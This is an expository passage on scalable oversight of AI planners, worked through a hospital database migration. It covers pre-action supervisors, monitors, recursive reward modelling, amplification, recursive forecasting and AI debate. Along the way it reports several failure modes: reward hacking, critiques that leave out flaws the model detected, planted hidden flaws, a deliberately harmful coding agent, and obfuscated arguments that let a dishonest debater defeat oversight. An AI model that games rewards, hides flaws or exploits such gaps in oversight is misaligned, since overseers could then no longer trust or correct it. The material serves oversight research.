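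Early commitments can make staged approval fail even if every step is reversible. Suppose a hospital plan has four stages that cost 30 each and a benefit of 100 that arrives only at the end. A committee that saw the whole plan would refuse it, because the total cost is 120. But a committee that reviews one stage at a time may approve the first as a cheap trial. Finishing then costs 90 for a benefit of 100, so it makes sense to continue, and the same is true at every later review. The hospital ends up 20 worse off, although each decision after the first was correct.

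A supervisor can protect itself by asking the planner to schedule the most informative steps first and the steps that are hardest to undo last. The hospital could start by copying one small department while keeping both the log and the summary, then delete ten records from the new database before that day's count to test whether the check detects the loss. The check would miss it, and the committee would learn this in a week, while it was still easy to keep the detailed log for the rest of the hospital. But someone has to suspect the check before they think to test it.

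### Stepping in before an irreversible action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI supervisors can prevent failures by reviewing irreversible actions just before they happen. An agent handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in an online shop's simulated back office. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. Before each refund, cancellation, e-mail, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was finished, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could step in only once per run and did not know how the run would end.

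The researchers used 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 heading for success. When a supervisor stepped in, they restored the simulation to that moment, replaced the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs, they subtracted the success rate of runs restarted from the same moment with the agent's original action, to exclude successes the agent would have had anyway.

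They also gave four of the supervisors the complete failed runs, said that they had failed, and asked for the one replacement that would have fixed them. The table shows how many percentage points each supervisor added to the agent's success rate on the failing runs:

| Supervisor | Told of the failure afterwards | Watching live | Needless interventions in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
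| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was 14.5 points worse at preventing failures than at repairing them afterwards, while the other three models showed no clear difference. Sol usually stepped in early and made the agent read something, such as a document it had skipped. The agent then made the decisive choice on its own and could repeat its mistake. This suggests that a supervisor that explains past failures well may still be poor at choosing when to act. However, Canale and Soulis found this in only one model, and their estimate is imprecise.

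DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had also been the agent in about two-thirds of the failing runs. As a supervisor, it prevented many failures that it had caused as the agent, which supports Christiano's hope that a supervisor can use whatever the planner has. It also reasoned at length, averaging 8,660 tokens of reasoning and answer per verdict.

The conditions were favourable in other ways. The researchers deliberately used small models as agents, so the supervisors were often more capable than the systems they supervised. The designers had listed the irreversible actions in advance. They also chose failing runs in which the agent rarely recovered by itself, and 71% of all runs failed. If only 2% of runs were heading for failure and a supervisor stepped in needlessly in 12% of the others, the rate suggested by three in 25, 1,000 runs would produce about 118 needless interventions and 20 useful ones.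 Needless interventions did almost no damage in the shop, but hospital staff might start to ignore a supervisor that was usually wrong.

### Finding the decisions that need a second look

A supervisor who reviews each stage also needs to know where to look. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can pick out the decisions in a software agent's work that a user should verify, and find the evidence for them. Their benchmark has three parts:

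- Researchers removed requirements from a task's description, and the monitor had to find the behaviour in the program that the description no longer settled.
- Researchers made five changes to a program that each broke a documented requirement but passed the existing tests, and the monitor had to find them.
- The monitor read real sessions between users and agents, up to the point where the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision behind the objection.

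The second part closely resembles the hospital's problem. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct also counts similar answers. The score it reports then means something different, but every test passes.

Sun and colleagues then built a tool that sorts the evidence before the monitor reads it. For a program, it links each condition to the operation it triggers and the result. For a session, it links each request to the agent's actions and reply. It then connects related items and shows the monitor the source of each. The tool follows fixed rules instead of using a language model, so it should not add a model's mistakes. The monitor still has to judge whether a decision matters.

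They compared eight models with and without the tool on nine measures. Scores rose in 67 of the 72 comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. On the second part of the benchmark, the tool raised one of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from 0.464 to 0.671. But even with the tool, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 on any measure for the real sessions, so monitors still miss many decisions that users later object to.

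The benchmark also shows why written requirements matter. A monitor can find a swapped scoring rule because the documentation specifies the correct one. The hospital's original plan doesn't specify the log's purpose, so a monitor that compares the plan with its documentation would find no conflict in month 2.

### Deciding when to defer

An agent could also decide for itself when to stop and ask. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which adjusts its penalty λ as results come in, allows this if the safe default is to ask a person. The agent compares a proposed action a with the default d by

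value of a to the agent − λ · (sum of the overseers' |score of a − score of d|)

The default has no penalty, because the penalty depends on how much an option's scores differ from the default's. Suppose the hospital's planner values replacing the log 10 points above the default of asking the committee. Three overseers give the two options scores that differ by 1, 0 and 1, so the penalty for replacing the log is 2λ. The planner asks the committee if λ is 5 or more and otherwise replaces the log.

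The overseers do not have to agree on what is best, and each can watch for one kind of problem. In one experiment, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent deliberately trying to do harm. In another, the method greatly reduced unethical actions in text-based games with little loss of reward. The coding tasks were independent, so only the games tested the method on a sequence of decisions.

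The method's guarantee requires that enough caution eventually prevents harm. An interaction flaw can break this condition. If no overseer sees any difference between replacing the log and leaving it alone, the penalty is zero for every value of λ, and the planner replaces the log.

Early commitments can also undermine stage-by-stage checking, because stopping to ask may no longer be a safe default. Suppose a hospital is changing databases, and by month 11 half its staff use the new one and half the old one. If the planner then stops to ask, doctors will keep writing in both, and the two sets of records will diverge until somebody decides what to do.

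The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so a target of 5% allows one harmful action in twenty. That may be acceptable for small mistakes that staff can correct. But the hospital will erase its old database only once, and later good behaviour cannot make up for a harmful erasure. For a step like this, the committee needs a fixed rule, such as keeping the old database until someone other than the planner has compared the two sets of records one by one.

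## Assistants that help judge, and who judges them

A fixed rule about the old database guards against a danger the committee already knows about. To find dangers it has not thought of, the committee could ask an AI assistant to look for faults in the plan. It would then have to judge the assistant's advice, and might want a second assistant for that. In 2018 researchers proposed training schemes that use this kind of recursive evaluation.

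### One agent plans and another objects

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a scheme with no assistants. A person judges the results of an agent's work. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to score well with the reward model. The person doesn't need to know how to produce a good result, but the scheme fails when they can't recognise one, for example because its effects come late.

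In recursive reward modelling, developers first train agent A₁ on a narrow task that a person can judge alone. A₁ then helps the person judge A₂, A₂ helps the person judge A₃, and so on. When the task is planning, one agent, the planner, proposes a plan and another, the critic, names its largest weakness. The person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly. The planner does well if the person accepts the plan, and the critic does well if the person upholds the objection.

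At the hospital, the critic might say that a lost record lowers both of the totals that the planner compares in month 9. A committee member who hadn't thought of this could confirm it in a few minutes with the example of 1,200 lost records. Most programmers failed to think of the right test when they had to find silent defects unaided, so a critic could help a great deal.

Leike and colleagues describe the growing chain in the notation of logic, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Let φ be the person's final yes or no:

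| Question | In symbols | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a plan that the person approves? | ∃x φ(x) | The person can judge a plan unaided |
| Is there a plan that withstands every objection? | ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) | The critic finds a serious objection whenever one exists, and the person can judge it |
| Is there a plan such that every objection has an answer? | ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z) | Another agent also finds the answer whenever one exists, and the person can judge whether it meets the objection |

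Suppose the critic objects that a power cut during copying could corrupt the records. An answer might be that the copying program restarts from the last complete record. The objection about month 9 has no such answer, because the plan ends by erasing the only other copy.

A plan needs another level when the person can't judge the objection alone, not merely because the plan is longer. Each level leaves the person with a narrower question, but the person must also rely on one more agent to search well. If the critic overlooks some kind of flaw, "for every objection" covers only the objections that this critic thinks of, and training will favour plans with that flaw. Leike and colleagues show a simple case of this from Atari games. When researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it, the agent's score according to the model rose while its true score plummeted.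 They suggest that people keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

The scheme depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough, and the second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that the second fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the agent also has to explain its answer. "Will this plan lose records?" is a yes-or-no question, so the committee should reward a critic for its explanation and not for a bare yes.

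The committee also has to divide the judging so that no part of the plan is left out. If it asks assistants about cost, downtime and staff training, but nobody asks whether the final check can fail, the planner can do anything it likes with the check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent list what to assess and another look for what the list is missing.

### Splitting the work itself

Recursive reward modelling divides only the judging of a plan and does not restrict how the planner writes it. Iterated amplification also divides the task itself. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a question by asking several copies of a model smaller questions and combining their replies. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself. The person can answer harder questions with copies of the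 improved model, and the cycle repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person with access to a model M, and defines the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). If the person asks four sub-questions each time, five layers of delegation produce 4⁵ = 1,024 small questions in the last layer. After training, a single model approximates the work of that whole team.

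Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Learning from results would mean waiting ten years for each new data point. Instead, the person asks copies of the model to compare the designs' usefulness and costs and to search for risks. These questions can be split further, for instance by separating construction costs from maintenance costs. The person decides how much each consideration matters, and the model is supposed to learn these value judgments as it learns to evaluate designs.

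The experiments tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A short program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments don't show whether people can split real planning problems, because the program already knew how to split these.

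The method depends on a person with several copies of the model doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small, since even a team that is 10% better gives the model something to learn from. But interaction flaws can enter while the team is writing the plan. Suppose one copy is asked how to speed up a transfer and suggests a simpler log, while another is asked how to verify the transfer and suggests checking it against the log. Both replies are sensible, but the person combining them has to notice that the simpler log may not be enough for the check. The trained model may also solve the problem in a completely different way from the team, so a supervisor can't assume that the team's steps explain the model's plan.

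### Forecasting the next forecast

Both schemes let a person judge more at one moment. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead proposes spreading the judging over a series of steps, for questions whose answers arrive late. At each step, a model predicts what it will itself predict at the next. Developers reward each prediction for matching the next one, and only the last for matching what actually happened.

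Suppose the committee asks in January how likely it is that every patient's record will be in the new database at the end of the year. An outside auditor holds a list of all 400,000 record numbers and will settle the question in December. The developers penalise each forecast by the square of its error:

| Month | What the model predicts | Forecast | What it turns out to be | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
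| January | Its April forecast | 80% | 70% | 0.01 |
| April | Its July forecast | 70% | 45% | 0.0625 |
| July | Its October forecast | 45% | 20% | 0.0625 |
| October | The auditor's finding | 20% | Records missing, so 0% | 0.04 |

A single January forecast of 80% would receive a penalty of 0.64, but only after a year. In the chain, every forecast receives its penalty within three months. If the January model could foresee a mistake in the April forecast, the April model would have a reason to avoid it. The January model's best strategy is therefore to forecast what will really happen.

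Whether this works depends on the model's motives. Arun has in mind a model that can already forecast well but mainly cares about scoring well on whatever measure developers apply soon after it answers. Asked directly about next December, such a model would produce reasoning that looks impressive today, because any comparison with December's result would come too late to affect its score. The chain rewards accuracy within three months. It would not fix a model that cares about something else, such as pleasing whoever asks. The model also has to believe that developers will carry out the comparisons, and the developers have to stay in control of the rewards until the end.

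A model that has to learn to forecast from these penalties may improve slowly. Suppose four such plans run one after another, and at first the model forecasts 80% at every stage although the true chance is 20%. In the first year, only the October forecast is compared with the truth and corrected. The July forecast improves in the second year, the April forecast in the third and the January forecast in the fourth. A model that can generalise from one stage to another would learn faster.

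Errors can also build up along the chain. Arun distinguishes a mistake that enters once from a distortion that enters at every step. If the model knows too little about databases, its final forecast will be poor, but a longer chain need not make it worse. Suppose instead that each forecast is five points more optimistic than the one the model expects next. If the true chance is 20%, the October forecast is 25%, July's is 30%, April's is 35% and January's is 40%. With twelve monthly forecasts, the first would be 80%. If each step multiplied the forecast by 1.25 instead of adding five points, the first of the four quarterly forecasts would be 49%. Arun finds that this kind of bias grows linearly or exponentially depending on how developers score the forecasts.

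Training penalises the bias at each step, but the penalty is small relative to the noise from ordinary news. A five-point error adds 0.0025, while news added 0.0625 in each of two quarters above. If forecasts typically move by 20 points in a quarter, developers would need about 64 plans to be fairly sure that a five-point drift was not chance.

The proposal has two further limits that matter for plans. The last comparison must use a trustworthy result, such as the auditor's finding, not the planner's own "transfer verified". Arun also warns against using the forecasts as a training target for another system, which could learn to tamper with the measurements. A committee could therefore ask for a recursive forecast before approving a plan, but developers should not train the planner to write plans that earn good forecasts.

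### What tests of assisted judging have found

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of OpenAI models trained to write and criticise short summaries. People listed the flaws in summaries of passages a few thousand tokens long, and found about 50% more when they could draw on up to eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. The critiques raised the share of these flaws that people found from 27% to 45%, still less than half.

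Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more useful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. That is encouraging for a supervisor whose assistant improves along with the planner. But the researchers also had models choose the better of two summaries, using either the model's own judgment of whether a summary was flawed or its written critiques, which people checked. The models chose better using their own judgment, so their critiques left out some of what they could detect about flaws. This gap did not shrink in larger models.

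Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. Thirty-two graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first critique level, participants read two earlier answers before giving their own. At the second, they also read two critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for the initial answers, 83% at the first critique level, 91% at the second and 94% at the third.

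The deeper levels also took more work, because people had to write the material that the judges read. Wen and colleagues therefore compared them with a majority vote of people who had put in about as much effort. Judging critiques beat the vote among first-level critics by 0 to 4 percentage points on the five tasks. Each task had 64 questions, so the largest difference was under three questions. Much of the apparent gain came from having more people's work to draw on.

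They then used harder questions that AI models answered better than the participants did. A model wrote the answers and the critiques, and people gave the final verdict:

| Questions and model | Person alone | Reading two answers | Reading critiques as well | Reading critiques of critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
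| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Help made a large difference, and people were more accurate than the AI output they were reading in 10 of 12 comparisons. But in three of the four settings, they did worse with the last level of critiques than without it. If each set had 64 questions, these drops are only one to three questions, so they are weak evidence of a real decline. Still, they don't support the idea that each further level makes judging easier.

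Wen and colleagues removed from this test the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which favours assistants. When a model always gets a question wrong, its critiques are likely to contain the same error, and a supervisor most needs protection in those cases.

Other results suggest that people do not reliably benefit from working with AI. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have pulled them towards one opinion, which would make their agreement less informative, but four ratings of one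 paper cannot establish that. The AI also judged the original reviews superficial or inaccurate, to varying degrees, but found no faults in its own critique.

### Longer plans and deeper help

The tests on summaries and examination questions used material of roughly fixed length. The best evidence about length comes from tests in which AI models look for errors in records of agents' finished work. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate at judging individual steps on the longest quarter of runs, and 11 to 22 points worse at finding the first error. Gemini's accuracy stayed fairly stable when it reasoned before answering, so more reasoning may offset some of the loss.

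*DeFA* (2026) introduces a method that finds the step that caused a failure by tracing how steps depend on one another. On one benchmark, the method identified the exact step in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17% of runs with 33 to 130. It was still the most accurate method tested at every length.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives one reason this gets harder. The roughly 50 failed runs it examined contained 7.6 errors each on average, but only one critical error per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the noncritical errors. Longer runs contained more errors, so an assistant that reports every mistake gives the supervisor a longer list to search for the critical one.

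In these tests, the run is known to have failed and the assistant has to find where, which is in one way easier than judging a plan that may be sound. The labels are also disputable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 88 runs from Who&When, a collection that *DeFA* and *TRAJDEBUG* also use. In 37 of them, the original fault came before the step that human labelers marked as decisive. An assistant could therefore lose marks for identifying where a failure began. No study here measures how far an AI assistant extends a person's checking horizon as plans grow.

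The other worry is that errors compound as the chain of assistants grows. Leike and colleagues leave this question open. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight loss of accuracy with each layer of sub-questions, because a model has to get several sub-answers right to answer the question above them. Suppose each question depends on three sub-questions, and the smallest questions are answered correctly 99% of the time. The chance that all the smallest questions beneath a given question are answered correctly is then 97% with one layer, 91% with two, 76% with three and 44% with four.

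Voting, which kept the million-move puzzle free of mistakes, can reverse this. Suppose the person puts each sub-question to three copies of the model and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability about 3e². With three sub-questions, the whole answer is wrong with probability at most about 9e². This is less than e when e is below 1/9, or about 11%, so errors shrink from layer to layer below that rate and can grow above it.

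As with the puzzle, this works only if mistakes are independent, and the evidence that they are is weak. Acting as a critic, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered correctly 98% of the time when Wen and colleagues gave it two correct answers, but only 1% of the time when both were wrong. The questions with two wrong answers were probably harder, and newer models may do better.

In the theory of nested oversight by Engels and colleagues, extra steps help only if the task already favours the overseer. When that advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 rating points between the first trusted model and the system it must eventually control. In their game about hidden faults in code, two steps were best for a middle range of rating gaps and one step for larger gaps. A developer would need to measure how well assistants do on the actual task before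 deciding how many steps to use. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate, or against reward models that score each step, for agents in real use.

An assistant's warning also has to change what happens next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response undid its effects. A critic could tell the hospital in month 2 that the final check cannot fail, and the copying could still go ahead. To prevent that, the committee would have to decide beforehand that an unanswered objection stops the work, and name the person who can stop it.

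## Debate about a plan

When a critic objects to the hospital's plan, the planner will usually have an answer, and the committee has to decide who is right. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue before a judge. The defender, here the planner, claims that the plan is sound and supports this with several smaller claims. The opponent picks one it thinks is false, the defender splits that claim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a claim the judge can easily check alone. The judge rules only on this last claim, and the ruling decides the debate. The debate is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, the person has to judge the critic's whole objection.

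If each split has ten parts and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument ends in 1,000 small claims, and the judge checks one. This matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a model's own reasoning may be short, while a version that a person could check line by line may be too long for even the model to write out. The debaters use the short version to decide which part of the long one to expand.

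### The hospital's plan in a debate

Suppose the planner claims that the hospital will not lose any record for good. The debate might go like this:

| Claim in dispute | Smaller claims the planner offers | Claim the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital will not lose any record for good | Copying will move almost every record. The check in month 9 will reveal any loss. Staff will recover lost records before they erase the old database | The check will reveal any loss |
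| The check will reveal any loss | The check compares the daily summary with the number of records in the new database. A lost record makes the two totals differ | A lost record makes the totals differ |
| A lost record makes the totals differ | A lost record lowers the total in the new database. It does not lower the total in the summary | It does not lower the total in the summary |

To settle the last claim, the judge has to look at month 2, when the planner introduced the summary. The summary counts only the records that arrive, so the claim is false and the planner loses. The opponent starts from the check in month 9 and leads the judge back to the log in month 2. The judge compares only those two steps and needs to know almost nothing about databases.

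This works only if the smaller claims together prove the larger one. If the planner had split "the plan is sound" into "month 2 is sound", "months 3 to 8 are sound" and so on, each part might have survived a challenge, because the fault lies between the steps. So the judge has to check each split along the path, and the opponent has to be able to attack splits as well as claims. The opponent also has to notice the flaw.

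### Why a short debate can settle a long question

The shortest solution to the puzzle with a row of 60 switches has 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps, too many for a computer to check one by one. In a debate, the defender claims that the steps lead from the start to the goal and states the halfway position. The opponent picks the half it doubts, and the defender states the halfway position within that half. They repeat this until, after 60 rounds, a single step remains. The judge only has to check that this step follows the rules.

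Irving et al. proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can use debate to settle every question in PSPACE, including whether a STRIPS problem has a plan. Shah et al. note that letting the debaters cross-examine each other extends the result to NEXP, a harder class that contains problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down every intermediate result of a calculation, and the other points to a result that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the disputed result, its location and its two inputs. For a calculation with m elementary operations, this takes at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million operations and 33 for about a billion.

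These results assume optimal play, meaning that the honest debater always finds the best available reply, however much computation that takes. If the defender's claim about the switches is false, at least one half of the solution must be faulty, whatever halfway position the defender gives. But for a hard planning problem, finding the faulty half may be as difficult as answering the original question. The results also assume that the judge never gets the final check wrong.

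### When neither side can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In 2020 Beth Barnes reported on debates between people with human judges. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of her report, describes arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Her team had no remedy, and thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. Shah and colleagues define these obfuscated arguments as ones that break a claim into parts, only one of which is false, when neither debater knows which.

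In the standard example, x is the product of two different 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest defender claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which one. The opponent has to guess, and the defender then divides the chosen range again.

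With q parts per split and d rounds, the opponent reaches the false claim with probability 1/q^d. With ten parts and three rounds, an opponent who was correct from the start wins only one debate in a thousand.

The planner could defend "copying will not lose any records" in the same way, even if both models are nearly sure that a transfer this large will lose something. The planner divides the 400,000 records into ten blocks of 40,000, then divides whichever block the opponent picks. Neither model can tell which block contains the record that will go missing, so the planner can argue this way without hiding anything.

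*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate could reach a different verdict from the fully written-out argument. An earlier remedy made the defender write out the whole argument in advance, so that an honest opponent with limited computing power could always win. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, that nobody has to write the whole argument.

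### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a different remedy that doesn't require the opponent to find the false part. The defender, now called the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The opponent, now called the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses the part where it thinks the estimator is most wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and the judge rules on the last part chosen.

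Suppose the prover has split a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and nobody knows which, but the judge can rule on any part directly. The estimator says that exactly one part is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low. If the part is true, the prover earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It would also average zero by saying that 90% is too high. The prover therefore can't expect to gain by challenging the estimator, which has been honest about what it doesn't know.

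Before the last round there is no ruling to compare with. The protocol instead compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what its later probabilities for the parts imply. In round k, the prover receives

reward = r^k · a · (v − p)

and the estimator receives the negative of this. Here p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true. The prover sets a to 1 if it says p is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value v is 1 or 0, and comes from drawing answers to the parts at random according to the estimator's probabilities and combining them. In the last round, v is the judge's ruling. The rounds count down from d to 0 and r is at most 1, so later rounds usually pay more. The prover also earns r^(d+1) at the start if an answer drawn from the estimator's first probability matches its own.

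Later rounds carry larger rewards because a dishonest estimator could otherwise defeat a sound argument. Suppose all ten parts of a claim are true. The estimator can still say that the claim is false because one part, which it can't identify, is false. Its probability for the whole claim is off by 1, but its probability for each part is off by only 0.1. An honest prover can gain only 0.1 by exposing the error in one part, so that reward has to count ten times as much to offset the estimator's error on the whole claim.

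How much more the later rounds have to pay depends on how far small errors about the parts can distort the verdict on the whole, which the paper calls stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. In symbols, let z be the true answers to the parts, z′ a set of answers that may contain errors, and M the rule for combining them. Then for every ε:

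if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for each part i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ · ε

The protocol sets r to 1/ρ. If a claim needs all of its n parts to be true, ρ is n. If it needs only a majority, and two-thirds are true, ρ is about 4, because a liar would have to corrupt about a quarter of the true parts to change the result.

The paper proves that if the prover can answer every part and its splits are stable, an honest prover has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. It also proves, without assuming stability, that for every prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, so it errs on the side of caution.

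The proof constructs a good estimator from the true answers, so it shows that one exists but not how training would find it. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts per split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against a dishonest prover is an average over many questions, so it gives limited assurance about a single plan, such as a hospital's. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability.

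### What the October 2026 protocol adds

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) removes the estimator. The defender splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent calculates ρ for the split, and the defender loses at once if ρ exceeds a preset limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, with higher probability for parts that matter more to the outcome, and the debate moves on to that part. If the claim is false, the opponent picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and so catches the defender over d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

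Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 published papers support its view, and that a majority is enough. If the view is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so an opponent who samples one at random catches a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the defender says that only 50 papers support it, a single bad paper would overturn the result, and the defender loses because its argument is too fragile.

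With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. The full argument, split into 99 parts at each level, would have 970,299 claims at the bottom.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, so it would apply to the hospital's single plan. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The opponent does not need to know which part is false, only how the parts support the claim. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses the judge only by asking questions can do much better than about ρ^d rulings. That number comes from the argument itself, so a cleverer debate of the same kind would not avoid it.

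### Can plans for the open world be stable?

Many plans fail if any one step fails, so a single false forecast can ruin them. Suppose a plan has 1,024 necessary steps. Splitting it all at once gives ρ = 1,024. Splitting it in half repeatedly gives ρ = 2 at each of ten levels, which multiplies to 1,024 again. If nobody can locate the flaw, debate needs roughly as many rulings as checking every step would. The condition matters less for the hospital's flaw, because an opponent that understands the flaw can go straight to month 9.

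Stability also depends on which claim the committee asks the planner to defend. "The transfer will finish by month 12" might depend on dozens of forecasts being right. "The hospital will not lose any record for good" could still be true if a supplier went bankrupt and several departments were late. Suppose the hospital keeps the detailed log, makes a backup of the old database, and has an outsider compare the two databases record by record. If any one of these is enough to save the records, ρ is 1, because the claim can be false only if all three safeguards fail. An opponent could then expose a false claim by examining any of them. A rule that penalises delicate arguments would therefore give planners a reason to include spare safeguards, though these cost money.

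Some claims about a plan depend on every detail, such as whether each part supplies what the next one needs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the hope that computers could verify exact claims like these, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

A debate can also end in a forecast. The theory assumes that the judge evaluates the last claim correctly. In the hospital's debate, that claim was a fact the committee could read in the plan. But if the last claim is "the supplier will still be in business in October", the judge must again make a prediction, although only about one company.

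Long plans are also hard to debate in a fixed number of turns. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers claims that need K conditions to hold. An honest defender has to establish all K, while a dishonest opponent only has to avoid helping. The opponent can also raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the defender has to use a round to explain it away. An opponent of a good hospital plan could bring up power cuts, then floods, then strikes, until the judge loses patience.

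### Experiments with human judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early results, which were mixed. Studies from 2022 used QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly help judges. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped, while debates between GPT-4 models did not. In 2024, model debaters helped judges who could not see the passage, but results were less clear when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. The hospital's committee can already read the whole plan, so those gains may not carry over.

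*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 recruited people. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the main test, judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (guessing would give 50%). When a single model argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

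This is weaker evidence for debate than the title suggests. The debate group started with more wrong beliefs, so it had more to correct. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference between their final scores could be chance. The judges were not experts in the topics, but the researchers did not measure how much more the debaters knew. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

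The way debaters argue also affects the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical rewrite might have less effect.

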